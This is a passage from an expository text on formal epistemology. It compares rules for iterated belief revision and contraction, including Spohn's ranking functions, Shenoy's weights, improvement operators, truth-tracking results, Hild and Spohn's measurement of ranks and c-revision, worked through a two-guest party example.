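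Chandler and Booth have reservations about the condition because it implies that two agents with the same ordering who learn the same thing must end up with the same new ordering. They trace this consequence to the part of the condition that compares different initial states.

Spohn's shift violates the condition because it preserves the distance between *only Ann* and *both*. When *only Ann* moves to rank 0, its old rank determines how far *both* moves, and so whether *both* overtakes *neither*. If the κ-agent accepts with firmness 1 that Ann is coming, *both* and *neither* end up tied at rank 1, a tie that none of the three rules can produce.

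## Evidence that accumulates or repeats (from 1991)

The number in Spohn's shift sets how firmly an agent holds a belief after the evidence, whatever it thought before. Suppose a friend reports that Ann is coming, and the agent accepts this with firmness 2. If a second friend reports the same thing and the agent again accepts it with firmness 2, nothing changes. This is odd if the friends spoke to Ann separately, because two witnesses usually count for more than one. The alternative is to let the number measure how much weight the evidence adds to what the agent already thought.

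### Adding weights

Shenoy (1991), in *On Spohn's Rule for Revision of Beliefs*, gave a rule for this second reading. The evidence gets a ranking function ε of its own. For a report of weight 4 that Ann is coming, ε is 0 in worlds where she comes and 4 in all others. The agent adds the two ranks of each world and then subtracts the smallest total, so that some world has rank 0:

new rank of w = κ(w) + ε(w) − min {κ(v) + ε(v) : v is a world}.

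The order of the reports doesn't matter under this rule, because addition gives the same totals in any order. Subtracting one number from every world leaves the distances between worlds unchanged, so the agent could do all the subtracting at the end. If ranks are orders of magnitude of probability, the rule corresponds to Bayes's theorem. A weight of 4 then means the report would be four orders of magnitude less likely if Ann were staying away than if she were coming.

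Ann's coming has rank 2 in λ, so bringing it to firmness 2 takes a weight of 4. Bob's coming has rank 1, so bringing it to the same firmness takes a weight of 3. Adding both weights to λ gives the following result.

| World | Rank in λ | Added by the report about Ann | Added by the report about Bob | Total | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| only Bob | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
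| only Ann | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| both | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 |

The agent now believes that exactly one guest is coming and has no opinion on which. When it instead set each arrival to firmness 2 in turn, it believed whichever report came last. This happens because in λ, Ann's coming is evidence against Bob's. Once the agent has accepted the report about Ann, the rank of Bob's coming is 3, and bringing it to firmness 2 takes a weight of 5. If the report about Bob comes first, the report about Ann needs a weight of 6. Fixing the final firmness therefore gives the later report extra weight.

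In κ, the arrivals are independent, so the report about Ann leaves Bob's rank at 1, and the report about Bob needs a weight of 3 whichever report comes first. Both methods give rank 0 to *both*, 2 to *only Ann*, 2 to *only Bob* and 4 to *neither*.

Shenoy did not regard dependence on order as a fault in Spohn's rule. In his example, a listener with the curtains drawn hears a radio announcer say that it is snowing and accepts this with firmness 1. The listener then looks outside and concludes, also with firmness 1, that it is not snowing. Reversing the two shifts would reverse the conclusion, but the second number describes the state of someone who has already heard the radio, so it would not apply if the look outside had come first. The radio adds a weight of 1 for snow, and the look outside adds a weight of 2 against it, because it has to cancel the radio report and leave a belief of firmness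 1. With these weights, the listener ends up believing that it is not snowing in either order.

For any single change, the two readings are interchangeable. Shenoy proved that adding a suitable piece of evidence can produce any of Spohn's conditionalizations, including those on several possibilities at once, and that a suitable conditionalization can reproduce any such addition. The readings give different results when we apply the same number to a different starting state, because the weight of evidence needed to reach a given firmness depends on that state.

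Weights also make it easier to take back an old report. Suppose the λ-agent has added both reports and then learns that the one about Ann was a hoax. Subtracting 4 from the worlds without Ann and restoring the minimum to 0 gives *only Bob* 0, *neither* 2, *only Ann* 4 and *both* 5. The agent would have reached the same state from the report about Bob alone. Subtraction works however many reports have arrived since the one being withdrawn, whereas Spohn's reversal theorem covers the case where nothing else has happened since.

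Addition can build an initial state as well as revise one. Shenoy combined two generalizations, that most Republicans are not pacifists (weight 1) and that most Quakers are (weight 2). A world in which a stranger is a Republican, a Quaker and a pacifist violates only the first and gets rank 1. A world in which the stranger belongs to both groups but is not a pacifist violates only the second and gets rank 2. An agent who learns that the stranger belongs to both groups therefore believes with firmness 1 that the stranger is a pacifist. The computer scientist Gabriele Kern-Isberner later used penalties of this kind in c-revisions, a method for learning several rules together.

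The drawback is that the rule counts repeated evidence as new. Combining a ranking function with itself doubles every rank, so an agent who reads one newspaper report twice would believe it twice as firmly. Shenoy therefore restricted the rule to independent evidence, but he explained independence only by analogy with probability theory and thought a complete account would need another paper. If both friends heard about Ann from her sister, the agent should not add their reports as if they were independent. Spohn's reading spares the agent from putting a number on each report, but the agent must still judge how firm to be after hearing both friends, so the difficulty remains.

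### Small steps without numbers

Both readings require a number with each report. In *Improvement Operators*, Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2008) objected that "one has to find this new degree somewhere". They wanted an agent to become gradually more convinced as reports accumulate, using only a plausibility ordering and the news. Their operators drop the AGM requirement that the agent believe whatever it has just been told. A single report only makes the news more plausible, and enough repetitions make the agent believe it.

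When the agent improves its ordering by A, the A-worlds keep their order among themselves, as do the other worlds. The remaining pairs change as follows:

- An A-world that was tied with a world outside A moves ahead of it.
- An A-world that was one layer behind a world outside A draws level with it.
- An A-world that was further behind stays behind.

An A-world that was already ahead stays ahead. These conditions completely determine the new ordering. One can compute it by numbering the layers 0, 1, 2 and so on, adding 1 to the number of every world outside A, and ordering the worlds by the results. This is Shenoy's rule with a weight of 1, except that the agent renumbers the layers without gaps before each report.

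The table shows what happens when the party agents hear repeatedly that Ann is coming. The last two columns list the ranks of *neither*, *only Bob*, *only Ann* and *both*, in that order, under Shenoy's rule with a weight of 1 for each report.

| Reports | Ordering after improvement (= marks a tie) | Ranks from κ | Ranks from λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | neither, only Bob, only Ann, both | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 6 |
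| 1 | neither, only Bob = only Ann, both | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 1, 5 |
| 2 | neither = only Ann, only Bob = both | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 4 |
| 3 | only Ann, neither = both, only Bob | 1, 2, 0, 1 | 1, 2, 0, 4 |
| 4 | only Ann, both, neither, only Bob | 2, 3, 0, 1 | 2, 3, 0, 4 |

After one report the agent still believes Ann is staying away, after two it has no opinion, and after three it believes she is coming. Konieczny and Pino Pérez proved that repeating a report until the agent believes it amounts to a revision that satisfies the AGM postulates. If the reports continue, the ordering eventually becomes the one that lexicographic revision produces in a single step. In this example, it does so at the fourth report.

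Improvement matches the added weights at every step in the table for κ. For λ it differs from them at the second report, because *both* starts out less plausible in λ than in κ. With weights of 1, the λ-agent needs seven reports before it considers *both* more plausible than *neither*.

Even for κ, the match does not last, because the fifth and later reports that Ann is coming leave the improved ordering unchanged. If the agent then hears that Ann is not coming, it believes this after three reports, whether it had heard four reports that she was coming or forty. With added weights, three contrary reports are also enough after four favourable ones, but thirty-nine are needed after forty.

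Under improvement, unlike with weights, the order of reports can also affect the result. Suppose the agent hears once that Ann is coming and once that Bob is. If it hears about Ann first, it ends with *neither* and *only Bob* tied ahead of *only Ann* and *both*, so it still believes that Ann is staying away. If it hears about Bob first, all four worlds end up tied and it has no opinion on either guest. In κ with weights of 1, the report about Bob puts *neither* and *only Bob* at rank 0 and the other two worlds at rank 2. Improvement closes the gap at rank 1, which makes the next report about Ann more effective than it should be. Spohn's original objection to deleting blanks therefore applies to improvement too, although the steps are smaller.

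Improvement can restore ties between worlds, which is an advantage over most earlier rules that use only an ordering. Under natural, restrained and lexicographic revision, two worlds that the agent has once separated can never become tied again. After enough varied reports, no ties remain, and from then on each new report leaves the agent with an opinion on every question. Konieczny and Pino Pérez proved that improvement can turn any ordering into any other, given a suitable series of reports. Spohn's shifts can also restore ties, but they require numerical ranks.

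### Remembering the past and predicting the future

The arguments about these rules so far rely on judgements about what an agent should believe in particular cases. The philosopher Kevin Kelly remarked that "nobody ever asked" whether the rules were good at finding true beliefs, and he proposed testing them on that. His test comes from formal learning theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) describes as a study of how an agent should use observations to reach correct and informative conclusions.

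In *Iterated Belief Revision, Reliability, and Inductive Amnesia* (1999), Kelly applied this test to rules proposed by Spohn, Boutilier, Darwiche and Pearl, and others. The agent receives a series of observations and must reach true beliefs about the whole series, including the part still to come. Kelly found that how much an agent can learn depends sharply on the details of the rule it uses. Rules that follow minimal change very strictly cause what he called inductive amnesia, in which the agent can predict the future only if it cannot remember the past.

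A small example shows how the size of a shift can cause this. Suppose there is a party every week, and the agent is sure that Ann will either never come or start some week and never miss another. Initially *never* has rank 0 and every possible starting week has rank 1. Ann misses the first two parties and comes to the third. The agent accepts each week's observation in turn, with the same firmness every time, either 1 or 2.

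| Ann comes | Initial rank | Firmness 1: after two absences | Firmness 1: after the third party | Firmness 2: after two absences | Firmness 2: after the third party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| from week 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| from week 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| from week 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| from week 4 or later | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

With firmness 1, the agent correctly predicts that Ann will keep coming but no longer believes that she missed the first two parties. With firmness 2, it correctly believes that she missed the first two parties, came to the third and will keep coming.

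No other choice of initial ranks would solve the problem for the agent with firmness 1. Suppose it predicts after Ann's first absence that she will never come. Starting in week 2 then has a rank of at least 1, while starting in week 1 has a rank of exactly 1, because that is how firmly the agent accepted the absence. If Ann does come in week 2, both ranks drop by the same amount, so starting in week 1 remains at least as plausible as starting in week 2, and the agent can no longer believe that she missed the first party. The agent can preserve its memory of the absence by starting with every possibility at rank 0, but then it will never conclude that Ann is staying away for good, however many parties she misses.

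The low ceiling on firmness causes the trouble. Darwiche and Pearl's rank-based rule lowers the A-worlds until the best one is at 0 and raises every other world by 1, so repeated absences keep raising the early starting weeks. From the initial ranks in the table, this rule gives the right conclusion after the third party, although its step is only 1. Lexicographic revision does too.

Natural revision fails from this starting point in the same way as the shift with firmness 1. The two absences confirm what the agent already believes, so natural revision leaves the ordering unchanged, and the agent has no record of them when Ann appears. *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (Baccini, Christoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that natural revision, which it calls minimal revision, fails on even the least complex problems in Kelly's setting.

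### Which rules reach the truth

Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets (2014), in *Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision*, asked which rules can learn everything that is learnable. An agent hears an endless series of true reports, in which every true statement that could be reported eventually appears. The agent identifies the actual world in the limit if, from some point on, it regards that world alone as the most plausible. It need not know when it has reached that point. A rule is universal if it succeeds, from a suitable initial ordering, on every problem that some learning method can solve.

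Lexicographic revision is universal, and so is conditioning, which deletes every world where the latest report is false. Natural revision is not universal, and Baltag and colleagues' counterexample has the same structure as the party. Suppose at least one guest is coming and the agent hears only who is coming. If Ann alone is coming, every report says that Ann is coming, which is also true in *both*. To settle on *only Ann*, the agent must therefore have considered that world more plausible than *both* from the start. The same goes for *only Bob*. But if both guests are in fact coming, an agent using natural revision believes in Ann alone after each report about Ann and in Bob alone after each report about Bob, and *both* never moves up. Restrained revision fails in the same way because *both* is not tied with either of the worlds ahead of it.

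Ranks make a difference here even when the agent starts from the less favourable distances. If the λ-agent accepts every report with firmness 2, it first believes that only Ann is coming and then that only Bob is, just as it would under natural revision. But these two reports also reduce the rank of *both* from 6 to 1, a change that natural revision does not record. When the agent hears about Ann again, it concludes that both guests are coming, and it keeps that belief after further true reports.

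Conditioning and lexicographic revision are universal only under a condition that no ranking function of Spohn's kind can meet. Suppose an agent has to identify a whole number from reports such as "it is at most 10" or "it is at most 7". It can succeed by guessing the largest number the reports allow. This method corresponds to an ordering in which larger numbers are always more plausible, so no number is the most plausible at the start. But a ranking function must give some world rank 0, so an agent with ranks has to start by treating some number, say 5, as among the most plausible. If the true number is 8, every true report is compatible with 5, and an agent that keeps its beliefs whenever the news already follows from them will never rule out 5.

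Baltag and colleagues proved that no rule with this conservative feature is universal if every set of worlds must have most plausible members. Spohn's shift has the feature whenever the firmness is positive, so the result applies to it too. But if the agent can also receive negative reports, such as "it is not at most 7", conditioning and lexicographic revision succeed from any ordering that lists the possible worlds one after another, as 0, 1, 2 and so on.

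A single false report can make conditioning delete the actual world, and no later report can restore it. Lexicographic revision only makes that world less plausible. Baltag and colleagues proved that lexicographic revision remains universal if there are finitely many errors and the agent eventually hears a correction of each one, while natural revision and conditioning are not universal under these conditions.

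This is a strong argument for lexicographic revision over the other ordering-only rules, but it concerns only where the agent ends up. Eventual convergence does little to justify making Alice, in Jin and Thielscher's example, abandon her parents' teaching after one remark from a friend. Natural revision can also succeed. Baccini and colleagues proved that it does so on every problem in which some finite set of true reports singles out the actual world. An agent that starts with all worlds tied will succeed once the reports have excluded the others. Natural revision also succeeds, from a suitable initial ordering, when there are finitely many worlds and the agent can hear negative as well as positive reports.

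In the party example, negative reports would make each world identifiable in this way. For example, "Ann is coming" and "Bob is not coming" together leave only one possibility. An agent that starts with no opinion about either guest will then reach the truth by natural revision, but an agent that starts with the ordering shared by κ and λ may still fail. If both guests are coming, no true report is negative, and the agent keeps switching between *only Ann* and *only Bob* as before.

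## Recovering the numbers from patterns of belief (1997 to 2008)

The examples so far have treated κ and λ as different states of belief, but someone who accepts only plausibility orderings need not agree. The two agents have the same beliefs now and would still have the same beliefs after any single revision or contraction. They differ only in the rank they give *both*, which raises the question of what in their thinking corresponds to that difference. Spohn raised this question in 2007 and thought that pointing to vague feelings about the strength of belief would be a poor answer.

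Fermé and Rott (2004) made a similar complaint in *Revision by comparison*. They wanted agents to be able to accept new information with varying firmness, but found the meaning of Spohn's numbers largely unexplained, whereas many people think betting odds can explain what probabilities mean. They added that working with numbers is hard for real people, who are notoriously bad at reasoning with probabilities.

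In *Ranking Functions, AGM Style*, Spohn traced such doubts to the view that a theory of belief must start from what a person believes and may assume further structure only if the person's beliefs uniquely determine it. Plausibility orderings meet this standard, because a person's responses to every possible single piece of news determine the ordering, but ranks seemed not to. Spohn replied that philosophers had abandoned the standard decades earlier for good reasons. He did not expect this to convince anyone in the debate, so he set out to show that ranks meet the standard too. Numerical utilities offered a precedent, since they became acceptable only after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that preferences obeying certain axioms determine them, apart from the choice of a zero and a unit.

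In an unpublished 1997 manuscript, Matthias Hild found a way to do the same for ranks. Spohn had the same idea independently and published a rougher version in 1999. In *The Measurement of Ranks and the Laws of Iterated Contraction* (2008), Hild and Spohn showed how to reconstruct an agent's ranks, except for the unit, from what the agent would believe after giving up several beliefs in succession.

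### Giving up two beliefs

Giving up a belief is Spohn's conditionalization with n = 0, which lowers the lowest-ranked worlds where the belief is false to rank 0. Suppose each agent at the party gives up the belief that Ann is not coming and then the belief that Bob is not coming.

| World | κ | κ after the first contraction | κ after both | λ | λ after the first contraction | λ after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
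| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| only Bob | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| only Ann | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| both | 3 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

The κ-agent ends with no opinion on anything. The λ-agent has no opinion on whether Ann is coming or on whether Bob is, but it still believes that they will not both come. The two states therefore differ in what the agents would believe, and we can describe the difference without numbers. For example, someone who thinks Ann and Bob have quarrelled, if asked to leave open whether Ann is coming and whether Bob is, would still rule out both of them coming.

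The remaining belief depends on a comparison of two distances. The first contraction lowers *both* by the rank of *only Ann*, which leaves *both* at a rank equal to its distance from *only Ann*, 1 in κ and 4 in λ. *Only Bob* stays at distance 1 from *neither*. The second contraction lowers *only Bob* and *both* by the same amount, until the lower one reaches 0. The agent still rules out *both* exactly when the distance from *only Ann* to *both* is greater than the distance from *neither* to *only Bob*.

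In the earlier state, with *neither* at 0, *only Bob* at 2, *only Ann* at 4 and *both* at 5, each person's coming is a reason to believe the other will come. If the agent gives up its belief that Ann won't come, and then its belief that Bob won't, *both* is at 0 and *only Bob* at 1, so it believes that if Bob comes, Ann comes too. If it gives up the belief about Bob first, it believes instead that if Ann comes, Bob comes too. Spohn proved that the order of two contractions affects the resulting beliefs only if the two beliefs given up support each other, as they do here.

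Hansson (2010), in *Multiple and iterated contraction reduced to single-step single-sentence contraction*, used a different kind of framework and also found that the outcome of successive contractions unavoidably depends on their order. Hansson therefore often prefers to give up several beliefs at once. That may be better for the agent, but it would be useless for measuring ranks. Spohn's method of giving up several beliefs at once uses only the ordering of the worlds, so it leaves all three party agents believing that the two guests will not both come.

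### Why contraction and not revision

People learn things more often than they simply drop a belief, but revisions are harder to use as evidence because each one needs a firmness. After one revision, the agent's beliefs are the same whatever positive firmness we choose, but after a second they may depend on that choice, as the λ-agent's differing conclusions about Ann showed. To interpret such results, we would already need to know what one unit of firmness is, which is what we are trying to find out. Spohn considered using firmness 1 throughout but thought this would build an arbitrary number into the method.

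Contraction avoids the problem because firmness 0 only means that the agent does not believe the proposition, which we can check without a unit.

Spohn also considered measuring ranks by counting reports. If each report that Ann is coming adds a weight of 1, the rank of her coming is the number of reports the agent needs to stop disbelieving that she is coming. He found this method disappointing because the agent's beliefs change only after the right number of reports, so most single reports have no visible effect. Huber, in *The Consistency Argument for Ranking Functions*, also starts from a count of sources when he derives the ranking axioms from consistency and closure, whereas Hild and Spohn start from beliefs alone.

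### From comparisons to a scale

Single contractions are enough to find the order of the ranks. If an agent gives up the belief that neither A nor B is true, and then no longer believes not-A, it disbelieved A at most as strongly as B, so the rank of A is at most the rank of B. When either agent in the party example gives up the belief that nobody is coming, it still believes that Ann won't come but no longer believes that Bob won't, so Ann's coming has a higher rank than Bob's.

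Distances take more contractions. Let A, B, C and D be mutually exclusive propositions with finite ranks. To test whether κ(A) − κ(B) is at most κ(C) − κ(D), the agent gives up the following beliefs one after another, ignoring any that it does not hold:

- that neither A nor B is true;
- that neither C nor D is true;
- that neither A nor C is true;
- that neither B nor D is true.

The inequality holds if and only if the agent then believes neither not-A nor not-D. In the party example, let A be *both*, B *only Ann*, C *only Bob* and D *neither*. The beliefs to give up are that Ann is not coming, that Ann is coming, that Bob is not coming and that Bob is coming. The agents hold neither the second nor the fourth of these beliefs, so this test is the double contraction in the table.

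Spohn admits that people have no reliable intuitions about distances between four arbitrary propositions. But he thinks they have a good grasp of whether one thing is a reason for another, and a judgement about reasons amounts to a comparison of distances.

Once we can compare distances, we can build a scale in much the way that one marks out a ruler. We choose one distance as the unit, look for a proposition that lies the same distance further on, and continue from there. The general theory of difference measurement, which David Krantz and colleagues set out in 1971, specifies when comparisons of this kind determine numbers. Spohn's 2009 survey has an example. An agent has no idea what Tweety is, beyond not expecting a penguin, and gives these ranks to the eight possibilities:

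| | Bird, not a penguin | Bird and penguin | Neither bird nor penguin | Penguin, not a bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can fly | 0 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| Cannot fly | 2 | 1 | 0 | 8 |

Suppose we do not know these numbers and have only the comparisons. Three of the worlds are at rank 0, because the agent does not rule them out. We let the flightless bird that is a penguin have rank 1. The other ranks then follow:

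1. The flightless bird that is not a penguin lies as far above rank 1 as rank 1 lies above 0, so it has rank 2.
2. The flying bird that is a penguin lies as far above rank 2 as rank 2 lies above 0, so it has rank 4.
3. The flightless penguin that is not a bird lies as far above rank 4 as rank 4 lies above 0, so it has rank 8.
4. The flying penguin that is not a bird lies as far above rank 8 as rank 4 lies above rank 1, so it has rank 11.

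The last comparison means this agent thinks that if Tweety is a penguin, whether it is also a bird makes no difference to whether it can fly.

We could have given the first penguin rank 5 instead of 1, and then every other rank would have been five times as large. This unit is the only thing we can choose. With utilities we can also choose the zero, but rank 0 belongs to whatever the agent does not disbelieve. Ranks are therefore measurable on a ratio scale, like lengths, which we can give in metres or feet. It makes sense to say that *both* has three times the rank of *only Ann* in λ, but the number 6 means nothing until we have fixed a unit, and we cannot tell from contractions whether one person's unit is as large as another's. Two states that differ only in the unit agree after every series of contractions, though not always after revisions with a fixed firmness.

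### Too few worlds

The party example has too few worlds for this method. Suppose *neither*, *only Bob*, *only Ann* and *both* have ranks 0, x, y and z, in increasing order. Contractions then show only whether z is greater than, equal to or less than x + y, and nothing else about the distances. The first contraction that has any effect brings at least one of the three disbelieved worlds to rank 0, which leaves at most two others to compare.

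A state with ranks 0, 1, 2 and 4 agrees with λ after every series of contractions, since 4 and 6 are both greater than 3, but the two states revise differently. If each agent learns that Ann is coming and then that Bob is coming, with firmness 2 each time, the agent with *both* at 4 concludes that both are coming, while the λ-agent concludes that only Bob is.

We can distinguish the two states by adding a further subject. Suppose both agents give rank 1 to snow tonight and consider it independent of the guests. *Only Bob* with snow then has rank 2. Compare the step from *only Ann* to *both*, without snow, with the step from *neither* without snow to *only Bob* with snow. The second step has length 2 for both agents. The first has length 2 if *both* was at rank 4 but length 4 if *both* was at rank 6, and the four-part test detects this difference.

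Hild and Spohn's theorem therefore needs assumptions about how many propositions there are and how their ranks are spread:

- **Richness.** For every proposition with a finite rank, there are at least six mutually exclusive propositions with that same rank.
- **Fullness.** If one distance is no longer than another, some proposition marks off the shorter distance inside the longer one, starting from either end.
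- **The Archimedean condition.** Equal steps, however small, eventually go beyond any finite rank.

Every ranking function with real-valued ranks satisfies the Archimedean condition, but many lack richness or fullness. Even the Tweety example is not rich enough. Both distances in the first comparison use the world where Tweety is a flightless bird and a penguin, but the test requires four mutually exclusive propositions, and no other world has rank 1.

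In 1999 Spohn had used a different condition, which requires any distance between neighbouring ranks that is not minimal to equal some distance made up of at least two shorter steps. He acknowledged that not every ranking function satisfies it. With only three ranks, 0, x and y, his method can determine whether y is more than, equal to or less than twice x, but not by how much they differ. λ also fails the condition, because no other distance in it equals the step from 2 to 6.

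Real people have opinions on far more than two guests, so their beliefs may well be rich enough. Fullness is harder to justify, as the laws of iterated contraction show.

### Who would accept the laws?

The method yields ranks only if the agent gives up beliefs in a suitable pattern. Hild and Spohn describe this pattern by six laws, which the 2007 summary states as follows, in slightly more formal terms:

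- **Single contraction.** Each step obeys the AGM postulates for giving up one belief.
- **Strong vacuity.** An attempt to give up something the agent does not believe changes nothing, including the results of later contractions.
- **Restricted commutativity.** If an agent is to stop disbelieving each of two incompatible propositions, it may do so in either order.
- **Path independence.** The agent may instead begin by giving up its disbelief in "one or the other", and then, if it still disbelieves one of them, give up that disbelief as well. The result is the same.
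- **Order preservation.** A contraction respects the agent's earlier comparisons of plausibility in the way that the DP postulates require of a revision.
- **Iterability.** The laws still hold after any series of contractions.

*Only Ann* and *only Bob* are incompatible, so they can illustrate the two laws that go furthest beyond earlier work. The κ-agent can stop ruling out *only Ann* and then *only Bob*, or do so in the opposite order. It can also first give up its belief that the number of guests will not be exactly one, which brings *only Bob* to rank 0 and *only Ann* to rank 1. A further contraction then brings *only Ann* to 0. In every case, the agent ends with *neither*, *only Bob* and *only Ann* at 0 and *both* at 3.

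Restricted commutativity does not conflict with the earlier example in which order mattered. In that example, the agent stopped disbelieving two propositions, that Ann was coming and that Bob was coming. These propositions are compatible, so restricted commutativity does not apply to them.

Contractions by ranks always obey the six laws. Conversely, if an agent's contractions obey the laws and also satisfy richness, fullness and the Archimedean condition, some ranking function generates them. Spohn compares this to a completeness theorem in logic, a kind of result that AGM theory already had but ranking theory had lacked. He finds the laws intuitively convincing but concedes that "our intuitions are already shaped by ranking theory". This matters because the laws can support ranks only if they appeal to people who do not already accept ranks.

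In *On Iterated Contraction*, Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2017) used only orderings to state a counterpart to the DP postulates for giving up beliefs. Their postulates include order preservation but neither restricted commutativity nor path independence. If an agent in the party example gives up the belief that Ann is not coming, the postulates require *neither* and *only Ann* to come first, but allow *only Bob* and *both* to follow in either order or be tied. Ranks produce all three results. *Only Bob* comes before *both* in λ, the two are tied in κ, and *both* comes before *only Bob* when the arrivals support each other. The agent's initial ordering does not favour any of these results.

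A defender of orderings need not object to restricted commutativity or path independence, because an agent can obey all six laws without using numbers. One example is an agent that contracts in the spirit of natural revision. To give up a belief, it moves the most plausible worlds in which the belief is false to the front, beside the worlds already there, and leaves the rest of the ordering alone. If two sets of worlds do not overlap, the agent ends up moving the best worlds of each to the front, whichever set it takes first and whether or not it begins by searching both together.

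These contractions do not in general come from a ranking function. Contracting by ranks would shift all the worlds in which the belief is false, and so separate some of the less plausible ones from worlds they had been tied with, but this agent leaves those ties in place. Hild and Spohn's theorem still holds, because the agent violates fullness whenever its ordering has three or more layers. By the four-part test, each step up its ordering is longer than the entire distance below that step, so no proposition can mark off a short distance higher up. The agent would still violate fullness if each layer contained more worlds.

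Someone who believes only in orderings can thus accept every law but reject fullness. The theorem is still a good answer to the charge that ranks have no meaning. If an agent has ranks, and enough propositions to compare them, the numbers make a definite difference to what it would believe. The theorem gives weaker support to the claim that a rational agent must have ranks, since no one has defended fullness as a principle of rationality in its own right. Even agents with ranks might not all contract by Spohn's shift. Kern-Isberner, Bock and colleagues, for example, develop contraction operators for ranking functions from a general principle about preserving conditional beliefs.

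### A reference belief in place of a number

Fermé and Rott tried to do without the numbers. In their method, the agent accepts a piece of news at least as firmly as some other proposition, usually one it already believes. Suppose we believe that Graham has an offer from one company because someone told us so, and a colleague now reports that Graham is negotiating with another. We may be unable to put a number on our confidence in the colleague. But if we trust the colleague at least as much as the earlier informant, we can accept the news at least as firmly as we believe that Graham has the offer.

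To carry out the instruction, the agent finds the most plausible worlds in which the reference belief is false. It then moves back to their layer every more plausible world in which the news is false. Suppose an agent hears that Ann is coming to a party, and accepts this at least as firmly as its belief that Ann and Bob won't both come. The reference belief is false only in *both*, so *neither* and *only Bob* move back to the layer of *both*. In the new ordering, *only Ann* is the most plausible world and the other three are tied behind it.

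If the agent now hears that Bob is coming and uses the same reference belief, *only Ann* moves back as well. All four worlds are then tied, so the agent has no opinion about anything. The reference belief was too weak this time because, after the first report, the agent held it no more firmly than the belief that Bob was staying away. In such cases, the agent gives up the reference belief instead of accepting the news.

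Fermé and Rott acknowledge both difficulties. The agent cannot accept news that contradicts a belief at least as firm as the reference belief, and it may not be free to choose a firmer reference. Repeated changes also tend to erase distinctions between worlds. An agent that starts with no opinions can never acquire informative ones by this method alone, because it has only logical truths to use as references. Fermé and Rott suggest combining the method with natural or lexicographic revision, which introduce new distinctions, but the agent would then need a way to decide when to use each. Rott's *Two-Dimensional Belief Change* compares the method with bounded revision, which also takes a pair of sentences, and no number, as input.

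A reference belief answers Spohn's complaint that a rule that uses only an ordering treats all news as equally firm, but it does not replace the distances between worlds. Because κ and λ have the same ordering, the two reports leave both agents without any opinion, even though one agent takes the guests to be unconnected and the other expects them to avoid each other.

Hild and Spohn's measurement also depends on how the agent gives up beliefs. When Fermé and Rott's agent gives up a belief, it merges all the layers down to the first one that contains a world where the belief is false. If it gives up the belief that Ann is not coming, *neither*, *only Bob* and *only Ann* become equally plausible, so it also loses the belief that Bob is not coming. Learning again that Ann is not coming would not restore the belief about Bob. The AGM postulate for contraction called recovery requires that it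 should, so anyone who gives up beliefs in this way rejects the first of the six laws. The double contraction would then leave the κ-agent, like the λ-agent, believing that not both guests will come, and the test could no longer distinguish the two agents.

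## Learning several things at once and keeping independent matters apart (from 2001)

Most of the rules so far take one proposition at a time, but a single message often contains several. For example, a friend who has spoken to both guests may report that Ann is coming and that Bob is coming. If the agent treats this as the single proposition "both are coming" and later hears that Ann has cancelled, it will also drop the news about Bob under any rule that satisfies C2. If the agent instead accepts the two reports one after the other, the result can depend on which it accepts first, even though the order has no significance in the message.

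From 2001, Gabriele Kern-Isberner developed c-revision, which lets an agent learn a set of propositions at once. The set may also contain rules of the form "if A, then plausibly B".

### A penalty for each report

C-revision builds on Shenoy's idea of adding weights. Each input i has a penalty ηᵢ, a whole number that may be 0. A world keeps its old rank and gains the penalty of every input it violates, and the agent then shifts all the ranks back as under Shenoy's rule:

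new rank of w = κ(w) + (sum of ηᵢ over the inputs i that w violates) − (smallest total of any world).

Shenoy's weights measure the strength of the evidence, and they may be too small to convince the agent. With weights of 4 and 3, the λ-agent ended up believing that only one guest was coming. In c-revision, the agent must end up believing every input, and the penalties have to be large enough for that. Kern-Isberner, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *Total Preorders vs. Ranking Functions under Belief Revision*, state the requirement as one inequality for each input:

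ηᵢ > Vᵢ − Fᵢ.

Vᵢ is the lowest total among the worlds that verify input i, and Fᵢ is the lowest total among the worlds that violate it. Both totals include the penalties for the other inputs but leave out ηᵢ. The penalty ηᵢ must therefore exceed any amount by which Fᵢ is lower than Vᵢ. Each inequality contains the other penalties, so the agent has to solve them all together.

Suppose the κ-agent learns that Ann is coming and that Bob is coming. Among the worlds with Ann, *both* has a total of 3. Among the worlds without her, *only Bob* has a total of 1. The penalty for Ann's absence must therefore be greater than 2. For Bob, *both* has a total of 3 and *only Ann* has a total of 2, so the penalty for his absence must be greater than 1. The smallest penalties are 3 for Ann's absence and 2 for Bob's. The same calculation for λ gives 6 and 5.

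| World | κ | κ plus penalties | New rank | λ | λ plus penalties | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 11 | 5 |
| only Bob | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| only Ann | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| both | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Both agents now expect both guests. The arrivals were independent in κ and still are, since the rank of *neither* is the sum of the ranks of Ann's absence and Bob's. The λ-agent thought the guests were avoiding each other, and still does. If Ann cancels, the κ-agent still expects Bob with firmness 1, while the λ-agent expects him with firmness 4.

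Larger penalties would not have changed this relationship. *Both* and *neither* between them violate each report once, and so do *only Ann* and *only Bob*. If we add the ranks of the first pair and subtract the ranks of the second, the penalties cancel out, leaving 0 for κ and 3 for λ before and after the revision. Kern-Isberner had this kind of invariance in mind from the start, writing in *Conditional indifference and conditional preservation* that to preserve conditional beliefs "means to maintain numerical relationships".

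When the input is a single proposition A, c-revision is the same as Spohn's shift. A penalty of η leaves the agent believing A with firmness η + κ(not-A) − κ(A).

### Learning rules

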